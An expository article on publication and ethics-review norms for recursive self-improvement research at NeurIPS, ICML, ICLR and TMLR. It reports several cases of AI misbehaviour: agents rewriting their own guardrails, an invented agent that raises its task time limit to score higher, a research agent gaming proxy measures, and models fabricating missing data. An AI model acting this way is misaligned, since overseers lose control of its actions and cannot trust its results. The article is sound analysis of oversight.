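# Publication norms for recursive self-improvement research in machine learning

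## Self-improving AI research and how it gets published

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself, or improves the research that produces its successors, and the improved version then carries out the next round. Researchers in universities and companies publish methods for building systems that rewrite their own code, train on their own output, or run machine learning experiments with little human help. As in the rest of machine learning, they post papers on preprint servers such as arXiv without waiting for peer review, and may then publish them at conferences or in journals.

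A publication norm is a shared expectation about what a paper should contain and whether, when and in what form it should be published. Some norms are written rules that an institution can enforce, for instance by rejecting a paper that lacks a required statement. Others are habits that people follow because their colleagues do, such as posting a paper online before peer review, which no conference requires.

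### A single improvement loop

The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine could design better machines. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write one round of the modern version as three operations. Let Aₜ stand for the system at round t, meaning its models and the software around them. An operation P proposes a changed version, F gathers feedback on that version (test results, scores, a written critique), and R decides what to retain:

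Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

The retained system does the next round of work and also helps to produce the next proposal, which is what makes the process recursive.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small working example of a research loop that runs on a single graphics processor. A person writes instructions for an AI coding agent in a text file. The agent may change anything in the training code of a small language model, including its architecture and batch size, but not the separate file that prepares the data and measures the result. After each edit, the agent trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the average number of bits the model needs to encode a byte of text held back from training. It keeps the edit if that number has fallen, and otherwise discards it and tries something else. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100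 in a night. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, an article for Fortune, that one two-day run of 700 experiments found 20 changes that improved training time.

Strictly speaking, this loop is not recursive, because the agent doing the editing is a commercial model that stays the same all night, and the model that improves is a much smaller one that never takes over the editing. Whether the loop counts as recursive self-improvement depends on how broadly the system is defined. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it broadly, allowing the process to involve a combination of agents, people, automated tests and computers, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and they wrote in mid-2026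 that AI had not reached that point.

### Four things a system may improve

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the broadest survey of this literature, covers 1,250 arXiv papers posted between 2024 and mid-2026. It sorts them by how much people are still involved in the improvement process and by what the system improves: its behavior in use, its trained policy, its evaluator or the research process.

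Methods that improve a model's behavior during use leave its weights unchanged, except in a growing line of work that adjusts them during deployment. In the simplest case, a model writes code, runs the tests, reads the error message and revises, and the gain disappears when the task ends. To make the gain last, an agent may save a successful procedure to a library of reusable skills, or edit its own program, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Results are uneven. On the SkillsBench benchmark, skills written by people raised pass rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain.

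A model's policy is the way of responding that training has built into its weights. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model helps shape its own policy. The model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a script keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the researchers train the model on that reasoning and repeat the process. The survey counts 340 papers on loops of this general type.

The evaluator is whatever supplies the score: a test suite, a proof checker, or another model acting as judge. All the other loops depend on it, since a system that can raise its score without doing better work will tend to do so. The survey ranks proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators, followed by running the code against tests, then learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence. Demonstrated gains follow roughly the same order, though the survey bases this pattern on a reading of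 the papers, not on measurement. Of the 318 papers on evaluators, 82% date from 2026.

Systems that improve the research process choose and run experiments, and some, such as the AI Scientist, also write the paper. The survey places 139 papers in this category. Google's AlphaEvolve, which generates programs and keeps those that score best, found faster matrix-multiplication code and better data-center scheduling, and Google used such results in its own AI infrastructure. A-Evolve-Training came closer to a closed loop. It ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model (the tuning that follows a model's initial training) for four rounds over several weeks without human intervention, although people had fixed its objective and the range of changes it could try. It placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the top human entry.

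That last detail is why the survey needs its other scale, which *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, summarizes. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each update. In a human-on-the-loop system, updates happen automatically while people keep oversight and control over deployment. A closed loop runs without human intervention. The system in *CARE* is human-on-the-loop. It analyzes its errors and retrains the model automatically, but a new version has to pass evaluation and deployment gates before it serves customers. It is also bounded, meaning that fixed external criteria determine what counts as better. An open-ended system could also change its own improvement process.

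In the survey's main sample, output rose from fewer than ten papers per quarter in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026. ICLR (2026), one of the field's large conferences, hosted a workshop on the subject. Only 60 of the 1,250 papers deal with theory, limits and safety, though the counts per category are rough because the survey's search terms shaped its proportions. An arXiv sample also misses research that companies don't publish.

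### Harness and sandbox

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the code and commands the model writes, stores what later steps will need, and enforces limits such as a maximum running time. Research harnesses add more structure, such as a fixed experiment cycle or a tree search over ideas. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) notes that this structure can make agents more reliable but makes it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the harness and how much from the model. This matters for publication because the harness is often the part that researchers release. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites evidence that a better search program can replace a larger model. If so, a reader who downloads the harness gets much of the capability.

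A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach or change, such as files, the network, memory and processor time. A harness can set the same limits, but the agent may be able to change them. For example, if a script ends an experiment after an hour and the agent can edit that script, the agent can remove the limit, whereas it cannot remove one enforced by an operating system outside its reach. The evaluation file in *autoresearch* is labelled "do not modify"; a sandbox would make it read-only. The problem is worse with self-modifying agents, which may be able to rewrite their own guardrails. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), recommends running AI research agents in strict sandboxes without web access or any means of acquiring computing power. Readers can judge whether a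 team did this only if its paper includes a sandboxing disclosure, which describes how the team contained its system and what the system did against or outside those limits.

### Why publication might matter

A method is harder to contain than a trained frontier model, which is a very large file on guarded servers. A method is a few pages of text and some code, and anyone who has read it can use it. Karpathy released *autoresearch* under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the code. According to VentureBeat, the announcement drew more than 8.6 million views in two days, and the head of Hyperspace AI distributed the *autoresearch* loop across a peer-to-peer network. On the night of March 8–9, 35 agents on that network ran 333 experiments without supervision. Small training experiments like these are not hazardous in themselves, but the speed at which the code spread suggests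 how little time there would be to recall a hazardous method.

The fear about self-improvement research is that problems will accumulate, whereas the usual fear about a dangerous biology paper is that a reader will use it to make a pathogen. Anthropic describes the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behavior that departs from what their developers intended, could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. A modest version of this mechanism already exists. When one model both produces answers and grades them, it tends to over-reward the mistakes it is most confident about, and the next round of training reinforces them. None of this requires a malicious reader, so a reviewer could correctly conclude that nobody in particular would misuse a paper and still miss the concern, because each paper may add only one harmless-looking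 part.

Tomašev and colleagues think these risks may eventually conflict with the scientific norm of openness. They cite precedents for restraint, including the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and the 2011 dispute over bird-flu experiments. They favor structured access, in which trusted researchers use a sensitive system through a monitored connection without receiving a copy. But their argument is more developed for biology than for self-improvement, and their example of a risk for which openness may help attackers more than defenders is biological.

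The first argument for publishing this research as normal is that copying a published loop does not give someone a runaway process. They still need a trustworthy evaluator and computing power. Nearly all the loops in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* are bounded and have objectives that people chose, and loops cut off from outside information tend to stall. In one experiment in the survey, models from three providers criticized their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and a single outside check in the third round restarted progress.

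How much AI research depends on computing power is an open empirical question. The economists Whitfill and Wu used data on four leading AI developers to estimate whether research labor can replace computing power. It can in one of their models, but in the other, which accounts for the scale of the largest training runs, the two are complements, so a shortage of computing power holds back progress. Publishing a method carries much more risk if the first model is right, because if the second is right, the method is of little use to anyone without a large cluster.

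Openness also lets outsiders find faults. SciIntegrity-Bench gave seven leading models research tasks in which the only right answer was to admit failure, and 34.2% of the outcomes were integrity failures. When data were missing, all seven models fabricated some. Authors can also report such behavior in their own systems. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper on a self-improving research agent, acknowledges in its ethics statement that the agent gamed proxy measures of success on a small scale, and promises to report every instance. Defenders of open access add that restriction concentrates power and that wide access may speed up the discovery of countermeasures. A norm that kept academics from publishing would also do little about self-improvement work inside companies. At Anthropic, for example, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026.

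This is a strong case against treating every self-improvement paper as a hazard, but a weaker one for having no special norms. The theoretical limits apply to systems running without human direction, and as the survey acknowledges, none of them caps what bounded loops can achieve while people choose the direction. Scrutiny depends on authors reporting what went wrong, which a norm could require.

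### The path of a paper

Authors can decide not to publish a paper, and a company can refuse its employees permission to publish. Authors who go ahead usually post a preprint on arXiv, whose moderators can decline it. Before or after posting the preprint, they submit the paper to a venue, which is a conference, workshop or journal that selects papers by peer review. At a conference, the program chairs run the selection and can immediately reject a submission that breaks the rules on length or anonymity. Otherwise, several reviewers read it and recommend acceptance or rejection. At many large conferences, a reviewer can also raise an ethics flag if the paper may breach the venue's ethics rules, which sends it to separate reviewers who judge risks and harms. Both kinds of reviewers advise the program chairs, who make the final decision. At a journal, an editor makes it. Authors generally choose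 whether and when to release their code, although the site that hosts it can take it down.

A conference that rejects a paper months after its preprint appeared denies the authors a publication credit, but the method stays public. The authors and their employers are best placed to withhold a method because they act before anyone outside has seen it, but they act mostly by habit. Publication venues have written rules, but these govern what a paper must contain more than whether it becomes public.

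## The broader-impact statement NeurIPS introduced in 2020

In February 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, announced a rule that has since been much studied. Every submission would have to include a broader-impact statement, in which authors would describe the likely social consequences of their work. In the *Call For Papers* (2020), the program chairs told authors to cover ethical aspects and future consequences, and to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes."

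Brent Hecht and other computer scientists had proposed in 2018 that peer reviewers should expect papers to discuss harms as well as benefits (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, 2022). The NeurIPS chairs argued that machine learning now affected society so widely that researchers had to consider malicious uses and the consequences of failure. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, suggested to VentureBeat (2020) that the rule might also be a reaction to questionable papers at recent conferences, such as one on an algorithm that generated comments and could spread misinformation on social media.

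The statement went after the main text and did not count toward the eight-page limit. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) allowed those whose work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application, to write that a discussion of broader impact was not applicable.

Under the NeurIPS *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers judged whether the impact section was adequate and separately flagged any paper that raised ethical concerns, such as methods or data that reinforced unfair bias or had harm as their primary purpose. The flag was not supposed to affect the paper's score. If the area chair, the senior reviewer in charge of it, shared the concern, people with expertise in both ethics and machine learning would examine the paper.

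Accounts differ on how much power the ethics advisers had. In the call for papers, the chairs warned that they might reject a submission on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, and the conference's communications chair, Michael Littman, told VentureBeat that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers. But Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 papers with both an ethics flag and strong technical reviews went to the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets. Ethics may not have been the only reason for the four rejections, so they don't settle which account is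 right. The advisers saw about one in 700 of the more than 9,400 full submissions that year, and a poor impact statement was not enough by itself to get a paper rejected.

### The checklist that replaced it

The separate section lasted one year. The next program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. From then on, authors had to complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. One question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable, and the chairs said "no" was acceptable in some cases and was not grounds for rejection.

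The new question focused on harms, which authors had been more inclined to skip than benefits. But a discussion of harms now counted toward the page limit, so including one left less room for the rest of the paper. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room, though Ashurst, Hine and colleagues pointed out in *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) that authors could use the extra page for something else.

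In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) described the 2020 requirement as an experiment and acknowledged that NeurIPS had previously published no guidelines on what counted as an ethical problem. They asked, for example, whether a method could directly facilitate injury, raise safety concerns or cause serious environmental damage, and told authors to comment on foreseeable applications.

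The checklist has outlasted the statement. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for computational linguistics conferences, based its own checklist largely on the NeurIPS one. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) shows that the NeurIPS list had 15 questions by 2024. The question on broader impacts again covered both positive and negative effects, and another covered safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse.

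### What authors wrote

Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The median length was 138 words and the mean was 169, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable." The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. That statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

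The researchers counted opt-outs by reading all 361 statements of 60 words or fewer and assuming that longer ones were real attempts. They classified 185 statements as opt-outs, or 10% of all statements, including 45 ambiguous ones. The rate was 25% for theory papers, 24% for optimization papers and 2% for applications papers. Most theorists therefore attempted a statement, although NeurIPS had told them they did not have to.

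It is hard to count how many authors named a harm. Ashurst and colleagues searched the statements for synonyms of "positive" and "negative," excluding negated uses. They found at least one synonym of "positive" in 90% of statements and one of "negative" in 80%, with averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. Only 37% of statements contained a synonym of "limitation." The researchers call this method a crude proxy. It probably overstates how many authors described a harm to society, since a machine learning paper may use "negative" in technical terms such as "false negative."

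Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 statements and found, according to Ashurst and colleagues, that 24% discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment, 10% interpretability and 6% labor. Some authors left out negative effects or said there were none. Others wrote only about their work's effect on their technical field.

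Loss of control over AI systems is not among those six themes, and Ashurst and colleagues did not count it separately. Their list of the most frequent words related to societal impact includes "safety," with 202 occurrences, but the word could refer to anything from self-driving cars to medical devices. "Privacy" occurred 403 times. Some authors excluded long-term risks because they took the task to cover only immediate effects, such as those within the next six months. The data therefore cannot show how often long-term risks came up, but they do show that authors mostly wrote about harms the field already recognized.

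In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) anonymously surveyed researchers, including some who had not submitted to NeurIPS. The vast majority of authors who answered had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% of respondents had sought outside help. Some supporters of the requirement said the most valuable part was thinking through the broader impact of their work.

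When the separate section became optional, most authors stopped writing one. Liu and colleagues searched the 2021 papers and their appendices for five phrases, such as "broader impact" and "negative impact," and found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. The year before, 90% of papers had included at least an attempt. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an author could discuss a harm without using any of the five phrases. The researchers checked a dozen of the papers without a match and found no discussions. That sample is too small to rule out discussions in one in five of those papers, but even then the total share would be less than half.

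Authors who wrote a statement in 2021 were presumably the more willing ones, yet they seldom proposed ways to reduce harms. Liu and colleagues analyzed a random sample of 231 statements and found that authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 26 (11%), and described one they had already put into practice in five. In 84 statements, authors discussed benefits although the conference had asked about harms. Many passed responsibility to the people who would apply the method, to their subfield as a whole, or to future research.

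### The case for and against requiring statements

Prunkl and colleagues set out the fullest argument about what such a requirement can achieve. Researchers know their own methods best, so they may notice an application or a technical weakness before anyone else. An early warning gives engineers time to work on a remedy and policymakers time to prepare a rule before the technology spreads. Writing the statement may also lead researchers to choose different projects in future. And because thousands of authors answer the same question, readers can see where the field agrees or disagrees about a risk.

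Ashurst and colleagues found signs that the 2020 requirement had made authors reflect and had revealed which issues the field recognized. They found no evidence that it had helped anyone anticipate a harm or act on one, though statements from a single year could hardly have shown that.

One objection is that technical researchers are the wrong people to assess social impact. When NeurIPS announced the rule, Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the Vector Institute in Toronto, complained that it would "lead to trivialization of important issues," and argued for leaving social impact to researchers who specialize in it. Prunkl and colleagues note that nobody would ask an ethicist to add a paragraph on whether a definition of fairness is computationally feasible, and that asking a computer scientist for a paragraph on society may likewise imply that the subject is easy. A short, confident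 statement may also falsely reassure readers.

They cite a British experiment that supports this. Richard Owen and Nicola Goldberg studied a funding call that required nanoscience researchers to submit a register of the risks their projects might create. Very few applicants mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they felt out of their depth. The applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

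Raji answered Grosse's objection by saying that leaving the matter to specialists misunderstands a researcher's responsibility, especially in a field where companies turn results into products so quickly. Joseph Redmon, creator of the widely used object-detection system YOLO, said he had given up computer vision research because of its possible effects, and that almost nobody would publish work on facial recognition if the field took broader impact seriously. The British experiment suggests a compromise in which authors remain responsible for the statement but can consult specialists. Prunkl and colleagues recommend a pool of ethics experts for this purpose.

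Weak incentives are a harder problem to fix. Writing the statement takes time away from the experiments that decide whether the conference accepts the paper. Authors may also have reason not to be frank, since an employer may not want a list of its technology's dangers in print, and more than a third of the 2020 papers had at least one author employed by a company. Ashurst and colleagues found that authors in industry opted out of writing a statement slightly less often than academics did, but a company can still discourage candor in the statements, and its authors may choose risks that don't threaten its interests.

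Conferences could reject papers with poor statements, but reviewers would then need a standard for judging them. Detailed instructions make statements easier to compare, but Prunkl and colleagues warn that they also encourage boilerplate. Authors can fill in a checklist with boilerplate too. In 2024, Goldberg and colleagues tested a GPT-4-based assistant that compared authors' checklist answers with their papers, using 234 papers that authors had volunteered. Most of the authors who answered a follow-up survey found it useful. But when the researchers used AI to rewrite the justifications that accompany the answers, sometimes adding fabricated claims, the assistant became much more lenient. A current model might be harder to fool than GPT-4, but current models are also better at writing plausible justifications.

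Prunkl and colleagues nonetheless encourage conferences to make the statements part of peer review, possibly with unsatisfactory ones as grounds for rejection. They also suggest awarding prizes for good statements and encouraging researchers to cite them. These measures may improve the statements without changing the research, because authors write the statement after finishing the work. Ethics boards for research on human subjects, by contrast, review a project before it starts. An author who discovers a serious problem while drafting an impact statement can still withhold the paper or leave out a detail, but has strong professional reasons to submit it.

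### Statements in self-improvement papers

These rules have several gaps that affect research on self-improvement. A method that makes a coding agent better at editing its own program has no particular application, so in 2020 its authors could have written "not applicable." The method need not reinforce unfair bias and is not meant to injure anyone, so it would not have matched the examples of ethical concerns that NeurIPS gave reviewers. The 2024 question on safeguards refers to data and models, so researchers who release only a harness could reasonably decide that it does not apply to them, even when the harness provides much of the capability.

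The impact of recursive self-improvement research is harder to predict than that of most research, because the effect of one paper depends on others. Suppose one team publishes a better way for an agent to edit its harness, another publishes an evaluator that needs less compute, and a third publishes a way to retain skills between tasks. Each team may be right that its own paper changes little. Any danger would come from a system that combines all three, but the first team has to write its statement before the other two papers exist.

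Authors in other fields already use a version of this reasoning. Liu and colleagues quote a 2021 paper on clustering, a technique for grouping similar data, whose authors acknowledged that clustering methods could raise fairness and privacy problems but did not expect their own work to add to the known harms. Ethics reviewers sometimes accept the argument. One wrote that a type of image generator could be misused, but that this risk was not unique to that type and did not rule out accepting the paper. In 14 of the 96 ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read, the reviewer described the problem as part of a larger one in the field. If every team in self-improvement research makes the same argument, nobody assesses the combined effect, though it would be unfair to hold a single team responsible for a whole field.

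The usual concerns about misuse also offer little guidance on self-improvement research. In the 2021 sample, 33 statements attributed possible harm to malicious users and 41 warned against using a method outside its intended setting. A self-improvement loop could amplify a flaw even when a well-meaning developer used it as intended. Liu and colleagues urge authors to consider harm caused by well-intentioned people. One statement they quote came close to the concern about self-improvement. It discussed the risk that AI agents would not share human values, and suggested using data on human preferences to adjust and filter trained agents before deployment. That would not be enough for an agent that continues to modify itself afterward.

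Prunkl and colleagues' point about comparing many statements is a partial answer. If somebody regularly read the statements from the whole field and looked for parts that fit together, no single author would have to predict the combined effect. The 2021 change made this harder. Before it, Ashurst and colleagues could extract a labeled section from every paper, but after it, Liu and colleagues had to write a program to search for passages that might appear anywhere. The exercise also wouldn't work if most authors wrote only that their paper added no new risk.

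Authors can write more reliably about what their own system did than about its effects on society. Someone who builds on the research agent in the *Infinity Machine* paper, for example, knows from its ethics statement to look for gamed measures of success, and can design an evaluator that is harder to game. A forecast about society would help that person much less. Authors could also state what keeps their loop bounded, such as a fixed evaluator or a person who approves each change, and what they expect would happen if a user removed it.

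A question about negative societal impacts does not clearly call for authors to report that an agent gamed its measures, and they may hesitate to volunteer it. Such gaming casts doubt on the results as well as on the agent's safety, so disclosing it gives reviewers a reason to reject the paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2021, when they promised guidance telling reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harms.

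## Ethics review of a self-improvement paper at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and TMLR

Authors choose what to put in an impact statement, but in ethics review other people assess the paper. NeurIPS, ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) send flagged papers to ethics reviewers. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has a simpler process, in which the ordinary reviewers write down any concerns. None of the four has a rule about systems that improve themselves, so a reviewer who is worried about a paper on such a system has to raise the concern under a category meant for something else.

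### What the rules cover

The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook sets out a Code of Ethics with parts on academic integrity, potential harms caused by the research process, societal impact and potential harmful consequences, impact mitigation measures, and violations. The part on harms caused by the research process covers only human participants and data, although an agent's escape from its sandbox during an experiment would seem to belong there.

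The societal impact part lists eight areas: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias and fairness. Under safety, authors should consider whether their technology could injure or kill people through direct use, side effects or misuse. Under security, they should consider whether applications could open security holes or cause serious accidents in the real world, and if so, recommend or build protections. A self-modifying agent fits best under security, though the wording covers deployed applications, not what a system does in the laboratory.

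Under the clause on responsible release, authors should add safeguards when they release models with a high risk of misuse or dual use, for example by making users agree to a code of conduct. Like the checklist question on safeguards, this covers models but not harnesses. Authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. The next two clauses favor openness, saying that authors should make code and other research materials accessible for outside scrutiny and provide enough information for others to reproduce the results. A description of the code can be enough for this, so a cautious team could keep its harness private, but the Code does not require or recommend doing so.

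Reviewers and area chairs may flag a submission for a possible violation of the Code. Ethics reviewers then comment, and the authors can respond. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. NeurIPS can also investigate a paper at any time, including after publication, and revoke its published status. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and reports that it invited authors whose papers were rejected on ethical grounds in past years to revise and resubmit. If a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether its ethics reviews become public, so outsiders cannot reconstruct how the conference has treated self-improvement papers as a group.

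ICML adapted its guidelines from the NeurIPS Code but has fewer categories. ICML's *Research Ethics* lists six for flagging:

- discrimination, bias and fairness
- inappropriate potential applications and impact
- responsible research practice
- privacy and security
- legal compliance
- research integrity

ICML mentions security only alongside privacy, and its example is personal information in datasets. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods and must explain their decisions. But ICML accepts that some risks, particularly those from general-purpose methods applied in "unforeseeable or speculative ways," may fall outside the scope of the research and need not be addressed comprehensively. ICML's *Publication Ethics* for 2025 contained the same sentence. Strictly, it excuses authors only from a full discussion, but many will take it as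 permission not to discuss these risks at all.

ICML similarly tells area chairs that they can dismiss a flag without further discussion if the paper's contribution could apply equally to many other uses, or if its connection to the ethical concern is tenuous. This means theorists don't have to answer for every conceivable use of a theorem. It also makes it easy to dismiss concerns about a general method for improving agents, because such a method could, by design, apply to almost anything.

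ICLR's rules come closest to addressing self-improvement. Under its Code of Ethics, researchers should carefully analyze the emergent properties of systems and are obliged to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm." They should also disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties, including anyone who may deploy it. These duties could cover much of the misbehavior of self-modifying agents. But ICLR presents the Code as principles, not prescriptions, and last reviewed it in August 2020, though it had planned to review it annually at first.

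For the 2027 conference, whose submission deadline was in September 2026, ICLR requires authors to read and acknowledge the Code. If they think their paper raises questions under the Code, ICLR recommends an ethics statement of up to one page, which does not count toward the page limit. The suggested topics include "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications," which could cover a self-improvement method that would be risky if others used it. The statement is optional, and ICLR tells authors who know of no ethical issue that they do not need one.

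TMLR requires a broader-impact statement only for work that carries a significant risk of harm. Its review form has a "Broader impact concerns" field, where it asks reviewers to describe any ethical implications that would require such a statement or that an existing statement does not adequately address. In its ethics guidelines, TMLR expects authors to discuss the consequences of their work "while avoiding excessive speculation." It also acknowledges there that real-world impact often emerges from the cumulative progress of many papers and is therefore difficult to attribute to any one of them. Self-improvement research presents this difficulty, but TMLR has no procedure for dealing with it.

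The rules of the four venues do not mention self-improvement or loss of control over an AI system. The NeurIPS handbook uses the word "autonomy" only in "bodily autonomy," in a list of human rights, and weapons are the only autonomous systems it names as an ethical concern. TMLR's guidelines mention people's autonomy at work and the economic effects of automation. NeurIPS's instructions to ethics reviewers illustrate safety and security concerns with autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes, which all involve people misusing a system.

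The subject is familiar to people who attend these conferences. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research institute, lists a position paper titled *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* among its ICML 2026 contributions. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji called the code an initial version that would evolve as researchers developed new approaches.

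### An invented paper at each venue

In an invented example, a university team builds an agent from a commercial language model and a harness, and lets the agent rewrite the harness for 60 rounds. After each round, a script runs the new version on a coding benchmark and keeps it if the score has risen. The score climbs from 38% to 51%. Each task has a 20-minute limit, written in a settings file inside the harness. In round 23, the agent changes the 20 to 60. The change has no effect because the sandbox enforces its own 20-minute limit from outside the harness. The team discards that version. In its paper, the team reports the gain in the abstract and the attempt to extend the time limit in one sentence of an appendix. The team plans to release the harness.

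The edit can be explained by the script's reward for a higher score, since more time would let the agent finish more tasks. A careful reviewer would still want to know whether the agent made similar edits that the team missed, since these could account for part of the gain. The reviewer might also worry about people who download the harness and run it without an outer limit.

NeurIPS tells reviewers to flag a paper only for concerns serious enough to justify rejection if they prove correct, so one failed attempt to extend a time limit hardly warrants ticking "Major Concern: Safety and security," the obvious box on the review form. A reviewer who only wants a fuller account of the attempt would do better to select "no or very minor ethics concerns" and ask for it under the form's question about limitations. A reviewer could make a stronger case for flagging the paper over its planned release,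 arguing that someone running the harness without an outer limit might have a serious accident, which would bring the paper under the security clause.

Authors must complete the checklist and describe the agent's role in their method. They should state known or anticipated consequences, but they need no separate section on broader impact. The handbook does not specifically require them to report an attempt to change a limit. If a reviewer flags the paper, ethics reviewers comment on it, and the reviewers and area chair consider those comments. Only the program chairs can reject the paper on ethical grounds.

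The same handbook advises reviewers who run submitted code to do so in a container, a virtual machine or a cloud machine cut off from the network. But NeurIPS does not ask authors to describe the sandbox they used.

At ICML, none of the six named ethics categories on the review form fits a self-improvement paper well. "Privacy and Security" is mainly about personal data, and "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact" has weapons as its example. The best choice is the seventh option, "Other." The reviewer must explain the concern in detail, and the area chair can then dismiss the flag, ask the authors for more discussion, or send the paper to ethics review. Integrity problems such as plagiarism go through a separate process.

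The sentence about speculative risks lets the authors say little about the possibility that someone will one day use their method in a runaway process. But the agent did edit its time limit, so that risk is foreseeable, not speculative, and directly associated with the method. The authors should therefore discuss the attempt and explain how they handled it, and ICML strongly encourages them to propose a remedy. An area chair could easily miss the difference between these two risks and dismiss the flag because the method is general-purpose.

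If the area chair asks for an ethics review, ICML gets two. If the ethics reviewers find a problem that can't be fixed, an ethics chair acts as a third reviewer. The program chairs make the final decision. For accepted papers, ICML publishes the original submission, the reviews and the final version, so readers could see whether the authors had moved the sentence out of the appendix and whether a reviewer had asked them to.

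At ICLR, the reviewer could cite the duties to report signs of system risks and to disclose potential problems to people who may deploy the system, including anyone who downloads the harness. The authors could reply that a longer time limit on a coding test harms nobody and that the ethics statement is optional. Both positions are defensible under the Code. ICLR also lets anyone with an account comment under their own name during the public discussion, so an outside specialist in agent security could raise the point even if all the assigned reviewers missed it.

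It is less clear who would then judge the concern. According to ICLR's account of its 2023 process, the program chairs went through the flagged papers and handled those about models with potential ethical biases themselves if there was no deployment and no immediate harm. They sent concerns that were "tricky to conclude" to an ethics committee. The hypothetical paper could have gone to either group, and either could ask for changes. ICLR also reserves the right to reject, at any point, work that violates its Code.

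TMLR reviewers describe ethical concerns in a sentence or two under "Broader impact concerns" instead of ticking a box, and they do not have to classify the problem as one of safety, security or integrity. Authors must add a statement only if the work carries a significant risk of harm, and they could reasonably deny that it does. The action editor, who handles the paper, checks whether the authors have dealt with the concern. If the editor wants a reviewer with ethics expertise, or suspects that no statement could make the work acceptable, TMLR refers the matter to the editors-in-chief.

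At TMLR, it is more effective for the reviewer to treat the attempt as a question about evidence. One of the journal's two acceptance criteria is whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports a paper's claims. Reviewers also list the changes they want and say which are critical to their recommendation. A reviewer could therefore make acceptance depend on an audit of all 60 rounds for edits to limits, with the result reported in the main text. The authors would have to take that request seriously even if they thought the ethical concern far-fetched. Reviewers at the three conferences can make the same argument under soundness or quality.

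All of this assumes that somebody notices the sentence in the appendix. ICLR, ICML and TMLR do not require reviewers to read appendices, and NeurIPS does not require them to read supplementary material. If the authors had left the sentence out, a reviewer could have discovered the attempt only by examining the logs, assuming they were submitted. NeurIPS could investigate if it later learned of the omission, but the authors might reply that no rule had required them to report the attempt. That defense would be much weaker if the longer limit had worked and raised their score, because the omission would then have made their results misleading.

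### How often reviewers flag papers

Most of the published figures come from NeurIPS. According to the organizers' account of 2020, quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the conference rejected four papers that year because of ethical considerations, which suggests that it could already reject papers on those grounds before 2021. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the chairs rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds in 2021 because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. The chairs accepted eight other papers on condition that their authors made changes, and all of them did.

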